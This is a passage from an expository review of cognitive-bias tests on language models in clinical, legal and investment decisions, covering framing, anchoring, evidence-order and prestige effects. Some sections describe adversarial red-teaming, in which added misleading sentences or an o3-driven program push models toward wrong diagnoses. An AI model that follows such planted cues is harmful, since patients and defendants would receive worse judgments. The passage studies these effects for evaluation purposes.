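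GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had a gap of only −0.08 and would pass an ordinary check with reversed questions. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, whether the question was about approving or opposing the course. A bias toward the word "no" had presumably hidden this tendency. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had only small biases of every kind, but newer or larger models were not reliably less biased.

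Some of this inconsistency comes from the answer format. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' judgments. When Huang let the models answer in free text and had another model classify their decisions, the results agreed well with separate numerical ratings of the same courses of action (median correlation 0.87). FrameBench-HPS required a one-word recommendation even in its conversational version, so it is still unknown how much of its framing effect would remain in free text.

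## Bias cues in clinical recommendations

Zhang and colleagues did not give their healthcare scenarios to doctors, so their results cannot show whether a doctor would have been more consistent. In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) had already compared two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, with clinicians. They chose ten biases that affect medical decisions and wrote two versions of a vignette for each. According to *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025), the models answered both versions in the role of 500 invented clinicians of different specialties, experience levels, genders and locations. The figures for real clinicians came from earlier research.

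### Ten vignettes and 500 invented clinicians

In one vignette about a patient with lung cancer, GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of answers when the vignette included the survival rate and in 12% when it included the mortality rate. The gap was 63 points, compared with 34 points among physicians.

In the best-known version of this test, from 1982, Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked doctors, patients and students to choose between surgery and radiation. Of 100 patients who had surgery, 90 survived the operation and 34 were alive after five years. Of 100 who had radiation, all survived the treatment but only 22 were alive after five years. Either choice can be sensible, depending on how a patient weighs the risk of dying soon against the chance of living longer. "90 live" and "10 die" describe the same result, so the wording should not affect the choice.

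Another vignette tested the primacy effect, in which the first item carries extra weight. The patient had coughed up blood and had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Every GPT-4 answer listed pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, as a possible diagnosis when the vignette opened with the blood, but only 26% did when it opened with the lung disease. Order can be a hint, because doctors often put the most important finding first, but it doesn't justify leaving a potentially fatal condition off the list.

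In the hindsight vignette, GPT-4 judged the same emergency treatment inappropriate in 85% of answers when the patient died and in none when the patient recovered. The outcome cannot change what the doctors knew when they chose the treatment, although a death is some evidence of poor care. This bias would matter if a hospital used a model to review its doctors' past decisions, but it would not directly alter a patient's treatment.

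GPT-4 did well on base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test. Suppose a test detects 90% of infections and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If half of those tested are infected, a positive result means a 95% chance of infection. If only 1% are infected, most positive results come from healthy people, and the chance is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.15

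GPT-4 corrected for false positives in 94% of answers to one version of a vignette about a viral screening test and 93% of answers to the other. Clinicians in earlier studies struggled with this kind of reasoning, so a doctor who misreads a positive result could benefit from the model's advice.

Gemini 1.0 Pro, by contrast, showed no framing effect on the lung cancer vignette. On a vignette about pressure to order a test, it was less likely to order the test when someone requested it, which is the opposite of the usual human bias. A hospital that had tested only GPT-4 would therefore have learned little about Gemini's errors.

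The 500 invented clinicians make these results look more certain than they are. Their characteristics made little difference to the answers, so using 500 of them is close to running the same text 500 times. That is enough to show that GPT-4 reliably answers two versions of a vignette differently, but not how large the framing effect is across medicine, because there was only one framing vignette. The comparison with real clinicians is also loose, because they took part in separate experiments.

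Wang and Redelmeier (2025), in *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, then gave GPT-4 ten cases with and without the request "Please keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning." With the request, the answers were 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9% and no bias disappeared. Glover, in *In the era of AI, cognitive biases are not exclusive to humans*, adds that only 5% of the answers identified the right bias, while 16% discussed anchoring, which was irrelevant to all ten cases. A doctor may trust such an answer more because it looks careful, although the recommendation is nearly as biased as before.

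### Misleading sentences in exam questions

Another way to test a medical model is to take a question with a known answer and add a sentence that favours a wrong one. In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing examination. Their benchmark, BiasMedQA, has seven such sentences, each with a blank for a wrong option. The table gives four of them, with X for the wrong option, and the average loss of accuracy across six models.

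| Bias | Added sentence | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus | "You believe most of your colleagues think that X is the correct answer." | 24.9 |
| Frequency | "Most frequently, doctors diagnose this as X based on past cases." | 18.2 |
| Recency | "Recently, there was a patient with similar symptoms that you diagnosed with X." | 12.9 |
| Confirmation | "You were previously confident that the correct answer is X." | 8.1 |

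The other three sentences mentioned the patient's own diagnosis, the hospital's practice over ten years and the patient's cultural background, and each caused a drop of 8 to 13 points.

GPT-4 was the most accurate model, answering 72.7% of the original questions correctly, and its accuracy fell by only 5.1 points on average. The drop was 14 points with the false-consensus sentence and 0.2 points with the confirmation sentence. GPT-3.5 fell from 49.7% to 23.9% with the false-consensus sentence, about what guessing would achieve on questions with four or five options.

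Some of these losses are clearer signs of bias than others. If most doctors diagnose such patients with X, that is real evidence for X, whereas one recent patient is weak evidence about the next. The two sentences that caused the largest losses would also deserve considerable weight if they were true. A model that knows the right answer should still resist them, but the loss from the recency sentence is a clearer sign of a fault. Some combinations of sentence and question can't have made much sense either, since a hospital can use a drug for ten years but cannot use a diagnosis.

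Schmidgall and colleagues tried three remedies. A short warning about the particular bias raised accuracy by 3.5 to 6.5 points in five of the six models. Showing the model an example of a biased answer also helped GPT-4. Adding an example of a correct answer brought GPT-4's average to 75.2%, higher than its score without any misleading sentence. The examples must have helped it with exam questions in general, so the gain overstates its resistance to bias. The same pair of examples lowered Llama 2 70B's average by 4.1 points, and Google's PaLM 2 did not answer 99.5% of the questions that included them.

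More recent models, including some trained for step-by-step reasoning, also follow such sentences. Nicholas Dietrich of the University of Toronto and his colleagues tested ten models, five of them reasoning models, on 400 questions in the style of the radiology board examination, half of them with images. The cues were a confident, expert-sounding statement (authority), a suggestion that the more sophisticated answer was better (complexity), and a striking but misleading fact (anchoring). The Radiological Society of North America's report *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* gives the average accuracy.

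| Cue | Text questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Anchoring | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| Complexity | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Authority | 63.7% | 14.6% |

Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. On questions with images, the models scored below 25% under every cue, which means that the cues drew them to particular wrong answers. The models were already unsure of the images. A radiologist who asks for a second opinion wants an independent one, even if it is reasonable for an unsure reader to rely on a confident expert. The reasoning models were more accurate overall, and the other models lost disproportionately more accuracy on image questions. Instructing the models to find and disregard misleading cues restored 15.8 of the roughly 43 points they had lost on image questions.

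### Cases without answer options or a fixed answer

Many clinical decisions, unlike exam questions, have no single right answer. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 415 multiple-choice cases about matters such as triage and treatment. They used red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail.

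Each model first answered the original case five times, and its most common answer became the reference. Given the case and the reference answer, a separate program running on o3 added the sentence it judged most likely to change that answer. The sentence could cite the opinion of a department head, a recent bad outcome or the risk of a lawsuit. The model then answered the altered case five times, and the researchers recorded a bias event if its most common answer changed.

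The added sentence changed the answer in 81.1% of cases. On the same cases, changing the patient's identity, language or emotional tone changed the answer about 24% of the time. Random variation would affect all these comparisons equally, so it could explain at most about 24 of the 81 percentage points.

Still, the 81.1% figure is best read as a near-worst case rather than an error rate, and it is more relevant to deliberate manipulation than to an ordinary clinic. Physicians selected 304 of the cases from a public collection because they seemed likely to expose bias, and three clinicians wrote the other 111 for the same purpose. The cases were deliberately short on detail, and the program chose its sentence after it was given the answer it had to overturn. When a case has no settled answer, a department head's view is also evidence, and a junior doctor might reasonably follow it.

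Pan and colleagues also added misleading sentences to licensing exam questions. They call the sentences highly effective in their results section but ineffective in their discussion, where they suggest that models have learned to ignore such cues in familiar exam language. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the radiology results, in which the models followed misleading cues in exam-style questions.

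*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models on HIVMedQA, a benchmark that asks them to advise a junior clinician in free text instead of choosing from answer options. It includes 21 complex patient cases and a second copy of each with a false sentence that expresses a recency, frequency or status quo bias. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 5 against expert-approved answers.

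Among the models whose average score fell, the decline ranged from 0.04 points for the medical model Meditron 3-70B to 0.32 for the general model NVLM-D-72B. The smallest decline is within the variation between repeated runs. The largest is modest on a five-point scale, but some individual scores fell much further. In one case, the added sentence mentioned a recent patient with similar symptoms and lung cancer, and NVLM-D's score fell from 5 to 2.6. The model missed the correct diagnosis but did not name lung cancer, so a cue can make an answer worse even when the model does not repeat it. In another case, the sentence mentioned a recent treatment that had caused pancreatitis. Meditron then wrongly gave pancreatitis as the main adverse effect, and its safety score fell from 4.2 to 2.2.

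GPT-4o may also have been too lenient, since it rated safety 1.22 points higher on average than four clinicians did on nine of the answers. But test design probably explains most of the difference between these small declines and the 81.1%. In HIVMedQA, the questions had definite answers, and no program picked each sentence to overturn a particular answer.

### Inherited biases and possible strengths

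Mahajan, Obermeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in clinical large language models*, argue that models may inherit clinicians' biases and amplify them. These biases can enter through the training text, through the way people check and deploy a model, and through what a doctor types into it. Another risk is that an early wrong guess at the diagnosis can shape the rest of the answer, because a model generates each piece of text based on what came before.

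They also argue that models have strengths that could counter bias. In a study they cite, GPT-4's wrong initial diagnoses on difficult cases kept influencing its later reasoning. Accuracy improved when the researchers set up several model agents to challenge the first diagnosis. A hospital could use agents to challenge the diagnosis in every case, which would take doctors far too much time.

The comparison with clinicians supports only part of this argument. GPT-4's framing effect went in the same direction as the clinicians' and was larger, as amplification would predict. But some of Gemini's biases ran opposite to the human ones, and GPT-4 did not share the clinicians' difficulty with base rates, as it would have if it had simply inherited human biases. Handling base rates was the clearest strength in the vignettes, and it required no special arrangement of agents.

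### From a changed answer to a harmed patient

A bias cue harms a patient only if it reaches the model in ordinary use, the model follows it, the clinician accepts the advice, and the resulting care is worse. The tests above measure whether the model follows the cue, while trials of physicians who use model advice measure whether they accept that advice.

Little is known about how often misleading cues reach models in practice. Few doctors would type that most of their colleagues favour a particular answer, but ordinary records contain subtler anchors. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gives the example of a patient with a history of epilepsy who collapses and whose heart trace shows complete heart block. A model that diagnoses a seizure has anchored on the history and neglected the trace. Unlike the sentences in BiasMedQA, the history is true and relevant, so an instruction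 to ignore misleading information would not identify what to discard. Schmidgall and colleagues expect models to do worse with subtle cues than with blunt ones, but models might instead do better, because subtle cues usually don't name a wrong answer.

Conversation could also change the effect, since a model can ask questions before it answers. *AgentClinic*, a 2026 benchmark that Schmidgall also led, has one model play the doctor and interview a simulated patient. GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy fell from 52% to 48% when the patient had a cognitive bias and to 50.3% when the doctor had one. Neither loss is larger than GPT-4's average loss on BiasMedQA. But conversation may not protect a model. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang found losses of 7 to 39 points when a simulated patient held to a wrong self-diagnosis.

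The number of errors that misleading cues add in a clinic depends on how often the cues appear. If GPT-4's average loss of 5.1 points on BiasMedQA applied there, and one consultation in five contained such a cue, the cues would add roughly 10 wrong answers per 1,000 consultations. If one in 100 did, they would add roughly one per 2,000. By comparison, GPT-4 got 273 of every 1,000 exam questions wrong without any cue. Newer models make far fewer ordinary errors on these questions, so cues could account for a larger share of the errors that remain, unless resistance to cues has improved as much as knowledge.

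The harm from a wrong answer also depends on what the clinician does with it. If GPT-4 leaves pulmonary embolism off its list, a doctor who orders tests from that list might not order the scan that would find the clot. A doctor who has seen the patient cough up blood will probably think of an embolism anyway. Meditron's advice about pancreatitis is more dangerous, because a junior clinician who needs to ask about adverse effects is less able to spot the mistake.

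According to the 1982 lung cancer figures, if loss wording moved 100 patients from surgery to radiation, 10 fewer would die from the treatment, but 12 fewer would be alive five years later. Some of those patients would have preferred radiation anyway, but the others would have received a treatment that suited them less well because of how a statistic was worded.

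## Order, anchors and prestige in legal judgments

A judge who follows bad advice rarely finds out, because no later event reveals what the right sentence was, whereas a doctor may see the patient get worse. Courts therefore depend on consistency. The same evidence should lead to the same judgment, whatever the order of the witnesses or the social standing of the defendant. Legal professionals often fall short of this standard, and their record is the benchmark for the models.

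### Dice and prison sentences

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, asked experienced legal professionals to choose a sentence after hearing a demand for a particular one. Their sentences moved toward the demand when it came from an irrelevant source, when they knew it was random, and even when they produced it themselves by throwing dice. Kahneman gives figures for the dice version in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). The researchers had loaded the dice so that the total was always 3 or 9. Participants who threw a 3 gave a shoplifter 5 months on average, and those who threw a 9 gave 8 months. The anchoring index is (8 − 5) / (9 − 3) = 0.5, in the middle of the usual human range.

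Expertise and experience did not reduce the effect. The last of the four studies suggests why the effect is hard to notice. Incriminating arguments came to mind more easily for participants who had encountered a high sentencing demand, so a judge who reviews the reasons for an anchored sentence will find real arguments for it.

### The order of the evidence

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, repeated with two OpenAI models an experiment that Wojciechowski and colleagues had run on people in Poland. They used simplified English versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case began with the charges, followed by one passage of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence. They varied which passage came last, and whether the model rated the defendant's guilt only once, after reading everything, or also after the first passage. The model had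 to answer with only a number from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty).

GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) each gave 720 final ratings under the standard instructions. The people in the original experiment, who included judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople, gave 715. The table shows the average final rating.

| Rater | Ratings requested | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Gap |
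|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Under probability theory, the order of the two passages should not change the probability of guilt. Suppose the odds of guilt are even after the charges, the incriminating passage multiplies them by 4, and the exonerating passage halves them. The final odds are 1 × 4 × ½ = 2 in one order and 1 × ½ × 4 = 2 in the other, so the probability of guilt is 67% either way.

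People and both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, which is a recency effect. Averaged over the two procedures, the gap was 1.3 points for people, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. Some of GPT-5.2's small gap could be due to chance, because the six cases differed greatly in strength and may not have been spread evenly across conditions. But the order effect remained clear when Bessis and colleagues adjusted for the case, and lowering the models' randomness left the pattern almost unchanged.

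Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to give later statements more weight because writers often put updates and conclusions at the end. This weighting may be sensible for ordinary text, but courts fix the order of evidence by rule. In most criminal trials the prosecution presents its evidence first, so a model that read the evidence in trial order would tend to favour the defence. If a clerk pasted the files in the opposite order, it would tend to favour the prosecution.

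The extra rating is the closest thing to an anchor in this experiment, because the model can see it when giving its final rating. Bessis and colleagues mention anchoring as a possible explanation, but the averages fit it poorly. If the model anchored on its first rating, the extra rating should raise the final one when the incriminating passage comes first and lower it when the exonerating passage does. GPT-4o's final rating rose in both cases, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. In people, the extra rating had the opposite effect to the one anchoring predicts, lowering the final rating by 0.54 points when the incriminating passage came first and raising it by 0.39 when the exonerating passage did. It therefore strengthened their reaction to the latest evidence. GPT-5.2 came closer to the human pattern, with changes of −0.04 and +0.33.

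An experimenter could ask an unrelated question between the two passages to test whether the earlier guilt rating affects the final one or whether any extra step would do the same. Bessis and colleagues have not run that test. Whatever the cause, a prosecutor's office that asks GPT-4o for a preliminary view of each suspect will tend to get higher final ratings than one that asks only once.

The researchers also tried three changes to the general instructions, collecting another 720 ratings from each model for each version. Asking for careful, unhurried reasoning reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth, but did not reliably change GPT-5.2's. Asking GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating from details of the case increased its order effect by 0.39 points, nearly doubling it. Giving the models the role of an impartial legal expert did not reliably change the order effect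 in either, and it made GPT-5.2 slightly more sensitive to the extra rating. A court that asked for justification as a safeguard could make the problem worse. But the models never had to write the justification, and doing so might have a different effect.

The experiment covers two models from one company, and the cases are much shorter than a real file. Reversing the evidence also changes each passage's position in the prompt, so the effect could depend on position as well as on the sequence of arguments, though in practice the two always change together.

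### Sympathy and precedent

GPT-4o handled another kind of distraction much better. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave it a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had used to test 31 United States federal judges. The material came from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, the earlier rulings that courts normally follow.

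Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

They later compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges in a paper called *Silicon Formalism*. The task was to decide which state's law applied to a car accident that had injured a passenger. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the cases varied in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule sets a fixed test, such as the place of the accident, while a standard leaves more to judgment, for example by asking which state has the closest connection to the dispute. GPT-5 reached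 the legally correct result every time, while the judges sometimes did not.

A model that isn't swayed by sympathy applies the same law to unpopular people as to everyone else. Whether an injured passenger is likeable has no bearing on which state's law governs the accident, and a lower court's legal mistake is still a mistake when the defendant is repellent.

In a passage that the United States bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, Posner and Saran nevertheless count the judges' behaviour as a strength, because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They also argue that a model that decides like a student must be a worse judge than a professional, unless students are better judges than professionals. In a 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner added the explanation that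 models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision and leave out much of what moved the judge.

The argument from students assumes that judges' differences from students are improvements. But a throw of the dice influenced even the experienced experts studied by Englich and colleagues, so experience can fail to remove a bad habit and might also create one. A better argument is that sympathy has a proper place in some legal decisions. A judge choosing a sentence may consider remorse or hardship, and a model that ignored them would be making a mistake. Neither experiment on the models tests this, because both concern questions of law. The models ignored sympathy where they should have, but the experiments do not show whether the models would respond to it where the law allows.

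In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, though they accepted that a judge who departs from the expected result under a standard may be using legitimate discretion. Perfect scores on one dispute about a car accident are little evidence of how a model would decide cases in which the law is unsettled. A model that resists sympathy can also still be swayed by other irrelevant features, since the order of the evidence strongly affected GPT-4o.

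### Mock jurors and retired judges

Jurors decide facts rather than law, which leaves more room for irrelevant details to matter. Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an eight-page transcript of a mock sexual assault trial that Fraser and colleagues had used with people in 2023. The transcript's 24 versions varied the defendant's race, his job as a dentist or a landscaper, the number of accusers, and the delay before the report. Each model answered each version 32 times, for a total of 2,304 responses.

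The models put the probability of guilt at 64% on average and convicted in 21% of responses. People had put it at 59% and convicted in 49%. The models' combination is more defensible, since a juror who thinks guilt is 64% likely should have reasonable doubt. The models' probability ratings also varied less, with standard deviations from 2.7 points for Claude to 11.8 for o1, compared with 22 to 32 for people.

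The table shows how each feature changed the models' odds of convicting (the chance of a guilty verdict divided by the chance of an acquittal).

| Comparison | Odds of a guilty verdict | Effect on people in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Five accusers against one | 18.2 times higher | More guilty verdicts |
| Report after 5 years against 35 | 1.6 times higher | No robust effect |
| White defendant against Black | 1.6 times higher | More guilty verdicts |
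| Dentist against landscaper | 1.25 times higher | No robust effect |

Given the overall conviction rate of 21%, an odds ratio of 18 implies that the models convicted in about 3% of responses with one accuser and 39% with five, which is less than an 18-fold increase. Five independent accusations against the same man are real evidence against him, although Sun and colleagues call the effect of more accusers a bias and a logical fallacy. Courts often keep such evidence from jurors because jurors may give it too much weight. The delay is also partly relevant, because memories fade over 35 years.

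The defendant's race and job are clearer cases of bias. The gap between White and Black defendants was roughly 6 to 8 percentage points, in the same direction as the human gap. In the probability ratings, the gap came from GPT-4o and o1, while Claude showed no significant effect of race. The effect of the defendant's job depended on the method. The models convicted the dentist more often when they judged each transcript alone, but when o1 compared two transcripts side by side, it rated the landscaper as more likely to be guilty. A developer who tests for bias only by asking a model to compare two defendants could miss how it treats them one at a time.

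Sun and colleagues report no significant difference in verdicts between the models, but their regressions imply that Claude almost never convicted, so the 21% average describes no single model well. The models also answered nine questions before the verdict, including how worried they were about appearing racist and how credible the defendant was. These questions may have changed the verdicts, since an earlier rating changed GPT-4o's later ones in the experiment by Bessis and colleagues.

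Consistency was also the main result of *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), in which GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than those of 123 retired judges. There was no correct sentence, so the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. All the models deviated less from it than the judges did, and the researchers suggest that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

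This comparison favours any steady source of sentences, because the average squared distance from the benchmark has two parts:

average squared distance = (average sentence − benchmark)² + variance

Suppose that the judges average 60 months with a standard deviation of 20, and that a model averages 70 months with a standard deviation of 3. Measured from the judges' average, the mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) is 0 + 400 = 400 for the judges and 100 + 9 = 109 for the model. The model is closer to the benchmark, but it gives the typical defendant ten months more than the judges would. Lower disparity still benefits defendants, who should not serve longer because of which judge they drew. However, judges' individual errors partly cancel out across a court system, whereas a single model used everywhere would repeat its error in every case. If the judges share a bias, their average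 contains it too, so comparing a model with that average cannot reveal it.

### Prestigious defendants and expert witnesses

The dentist's higher conviction rate is the opposite of the usual halo effect, in which high-status defendants are treated more leniently. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, examined prestige more directly. Liu adapted a real employment discrimination case against Goldman Sachs and varied only whether the company was ordinary or prestigious. Five models decided whether the company was liable and how much compensation the employees should receive.

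| Model | Ordinary company | Prestigious company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | $12.5M | $24.8M | 1.98 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | $13.9M | $21.8M | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $11.9M | $25.1M | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $8.5M | $17.2M | 2.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $24.3M | $74.5M | 3.07 |

Every model awarded more against the prestigious company. The ratios average 2.15, compared with 3 in the analysis of jury awards that Liu uses as the human benchmark. The comparison is loose because the juries decided many different real cases. The ratios in the table are calculated from the dollar amounts. Liu's own table lists 3.02 for Gemini, while Liu's text gives 3.07 for Gemini and 1.46 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking.

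These slips matter less than the small number of runs. Each average comes from ten valid answers, without confidence intervals, and Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Ten awards averaging $24.3 million add up to only $243 million, so the $325 million award must come from the runs with the prestigious company. Without it, the remaining nine would average about $47 million and Gemini's ratio would fall from 3.07 to 1.92, so its apparent match with human juries depends on a single run.

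All five models leaned in the same direction, but this may not have been an error. Prestigious firms often pay more, so their employees may lose more when the firm discriminates against them. That would be a sensible inference from incomplete facts. Stating the employees' salaries and losses in both versions would rule out this explanation.

Liu's other tests of prestige gave weaker results. When a doctor or a receptionist had stolen from patients, DeepSeek gave the doctor about a year more. The other three models that answered gave the two defendants sentences within about three months of each other, some longer for the doctor and some for the receptionist. The human benchmark was eight months more for the high-prestige defendant. A longer sentence for the doctor may not be a bias, since a doctor who steals from patients abuses a greater trust. Claude gave no usable answer on this vignette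 or the next one.

In the next vignette, an expert witness from Yale or Ohio State testified that a defendant was mentally fit to stand trial, and the models rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10. Their ratings were 0.1 to 0.6 points lower with the Yale expert, while the human benchmark was 1.5 points lower. Liu treats this as a large reduction in bias, but the small gaps are hard to interpret as resistance to prestige. Testimony that a defendant is fit for trial helps the prosecution, so a more persuasive expert should, if anything, raise the likelihood of a death sentence.

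Liu also tested the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to see people as more moral because somebody has wronged them. On a nine-point scale, the models rated a student's character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher if a classmate had broken her iPad, while people rated it 0.5 points higher. Unlike people, the models did not rate a sexual assault victim lower if she had at first consented to intimacy. This may not be an improvement, because only the two ChatGPT models answered both versions. Both gave the top score of 9 each time, so the scale's upper limit could have hidden a difference.

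### Suggested numbers and drafted memos

Liu notes that damages awards are already prone to anchoring and that the models' awards varied widely even without an anchor, but did not test how the size of a plaintiff's claim affects them. Bessis and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Posner and Saran did not vary a prosecutor's demand either. There is therefore little direct evidence that a party's claim or demand anchors a model's legal judgment, although the best-known experiments on legal professionals concern this bias.

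Judging by tests of anchoring outside law, models that ignored random numbers on Jhang's factual questions might also ignore the dice. But a criminal sentence or damages award has no correct value for a model to remember, and Bose's results suggest that models rely on anchors most in such cases.

A prosecutor's sentencing demand is more informative than a throw of the dice but not fully reliable, because the prosecutor knows the case and also wants a conviction. A model can reasonably move its sentence somewhat toward the demand. To test whether it moves too far, an experimenter could present the same demands as coming from a prosecutor or from a pair of dice, and compare both sets of sentences with those the model gives without any demand.

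The model can also supply the suggestion. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) had GPT-3.5-Turbo write more than 140,000 legal memos about whether to prosecute. They started from 20 real police reports of shoplifting, drug possession, and possession with intent to distribute. They varied the suspect's name and race, the amount of detail in the instructions, and whether the memo was for a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. They also wrote a version of each report with a clear legal flaw, such as unconstitutional conduct by the police.

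Pulvino and colleagues found that the model consistently recommended prosecution, even when it wrote for the defence, there was little evidence, or the police had violated the suspect's constitutional rights. Such a violation can make the key evidence unusable in court, so a competent memo should at least treat it as a reason to drop the case. The researchers had expected differences by race but found no stark ones.

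GPT-3.5's recommendations hardly changed with something that should matter, which is the opposite of the order effect in GPT-4o's ratings. A test that changed only the suspect's race would have shown almost no problem with GPT-3.5. To catch this kind of fault, a test must also include pairs of cases that deserve different answers.

GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, and newer models may be better at detecting unlawful searches. Pulvino and colleagues warn that newer models may also be better at inferring race from names, so their racial bias could grow even as they miss fewer unlawful searches.

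The experiment did not test whether prosecutors would follow the memos. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, most of which does not use language models, has had at most modest effects on sentencing and pretrial decisions. A memo might have more influence than a score because it also provides arguments. In the dice research, a high demand made incriminating arguments easier to think of, and a memo that always favours prosecution gives the prosecutor such arguments directly.

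## Recency, framing and loss aversion in investment advice

Investors can check a forecast against what the market did next, whereas a prison sentence has no correct answer to look up. Monthly returns are mostly noise, so researchers average over thousands of forecasts. Advice is harder to check because it also depends on the client's age, savings and plans.

### One client and one right answer

Elena, an invented client, is 50 and saving for retirement. Her plan calls for 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds. She bought a stock fund for $40,000, and it peaked at $60,000, when she also had $40,000 in bonds. Last month the fund fell from $50,000 to $48,000, while the bonds stayed at $40,000. Stocks now make up 48,000 / 88,000 = 54.5% of her savings. If 60% is still right for her, she should move $4,800 from bonds into the fund, because 52,800 / 88,000 = 60%. She holds everything in a retirement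 account, so a sale has no tax consequences.

In forecasts, recency bias takes the form of extrapolation, or projecting recent returns forward. Last month's return is a poor guide to next month's, but an adviser who extrapolates from the fund's 4% loss expects another fall and tells Elena to wait or sell.

The way Elena describes the fund could produce a framing effect. She could write that it is "down 20% from its peak" or "up 20% since I bought it". Both are true, and she has $48,000 either way, so an adviser who says "sell" to one and "buy" to the other has made an error. But the phrases alone give different information, because a fund can be 20% below its peak without being above its purchase price. A fair test would give the purchase price, peak and current value in both versions and change only the summary phrase.

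Loss aversion could distort the advice if Elena had bought the fund at its peak and lost $12,000. The fund's prospects and her plan would be the same, so the right advice would be too. But an adviser who gives weight to the past loss might tell her to sell before she loses more, or to hold until she breaks even, which is a bet on a 25% rise. Individual investors tend toward the second mistake. In 1998 Terrance Odean reported that the owners of 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker realised 14.8% of their available gains but only 9.8% of their available losses. Economists call this the disposition effect, and loss aversion is one explanation for it.

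A past loss is sometimes relevant to investment advice. Selling at a loss in an ordinary taxable account may reduce the client's tax bill. A client who dwells on a loss may also be frightened enough to sell everything the next time the market falls, which is a reason to recommend fewer stocks.

### Recent returns in forecasts

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with participants in nearly 1,300 contests on Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the following week. The model received the ten stocks' returns for the previous 12 weeks, with names and dates removed so that it could not recall what had happened next.

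With earlier weeks held constant, a stock that had returned 10 percentage points more in the latest week ranked 3.9 places higher in GPT-4o's lists and 1.3 places higher in people's. People relied less on returns partly because they also had news and opinions to go on. But GPT-4o also gave the latest week 13 times the weight of the week before, compared with 5.5 times for people. Actual returns did not support this emphasis, since the latest week's return did not reliably predict the next week's, and returns in the three weeks before it predicted a small reversal. The more GPT-4o's ranking depended on past returns, the worse its highly ranked stocks tended to do.

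The pattern was weaker but still present when GPT-4o read price charts instead of numbers. It also appeared when the model judged whether the whole American stock market would rise, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar answers (correlation 0.78).

GPT-4o was also too optimistic. Given up to ten years of monthly returns for randomly chosen stocks, it forecast an average return of 2.2% for the next month. The average in the data was 1.4%, and the actual return was 1.1%. Compounded over a year, 2.2% a month is 30% and 1.1% is 14%, so Elena would save far too little if she followed a retirement plan built on such forecasts.

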